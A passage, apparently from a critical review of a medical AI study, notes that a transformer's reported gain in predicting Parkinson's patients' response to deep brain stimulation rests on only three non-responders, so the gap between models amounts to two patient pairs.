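They did test a change of hospital on a smaller problem, predicting which patients with Parkinson's disease would respond to deep brain stimulation. They trained on 66 patients from one dataset and tested on 37 from another. This time the spectral transformer used Fourier patterns, which are computed from a formula and need no fitting. It reached an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.794 for an ordinary vision transformer trained on the same patients and 0.765 for logistic regression on the same Fourier features. But only three of the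 37 test patients had not responded, so each AUC is based on 3 × 34 = 102 pairs of a responder and a non-responder, and the two transformers differed by a net two pairs.
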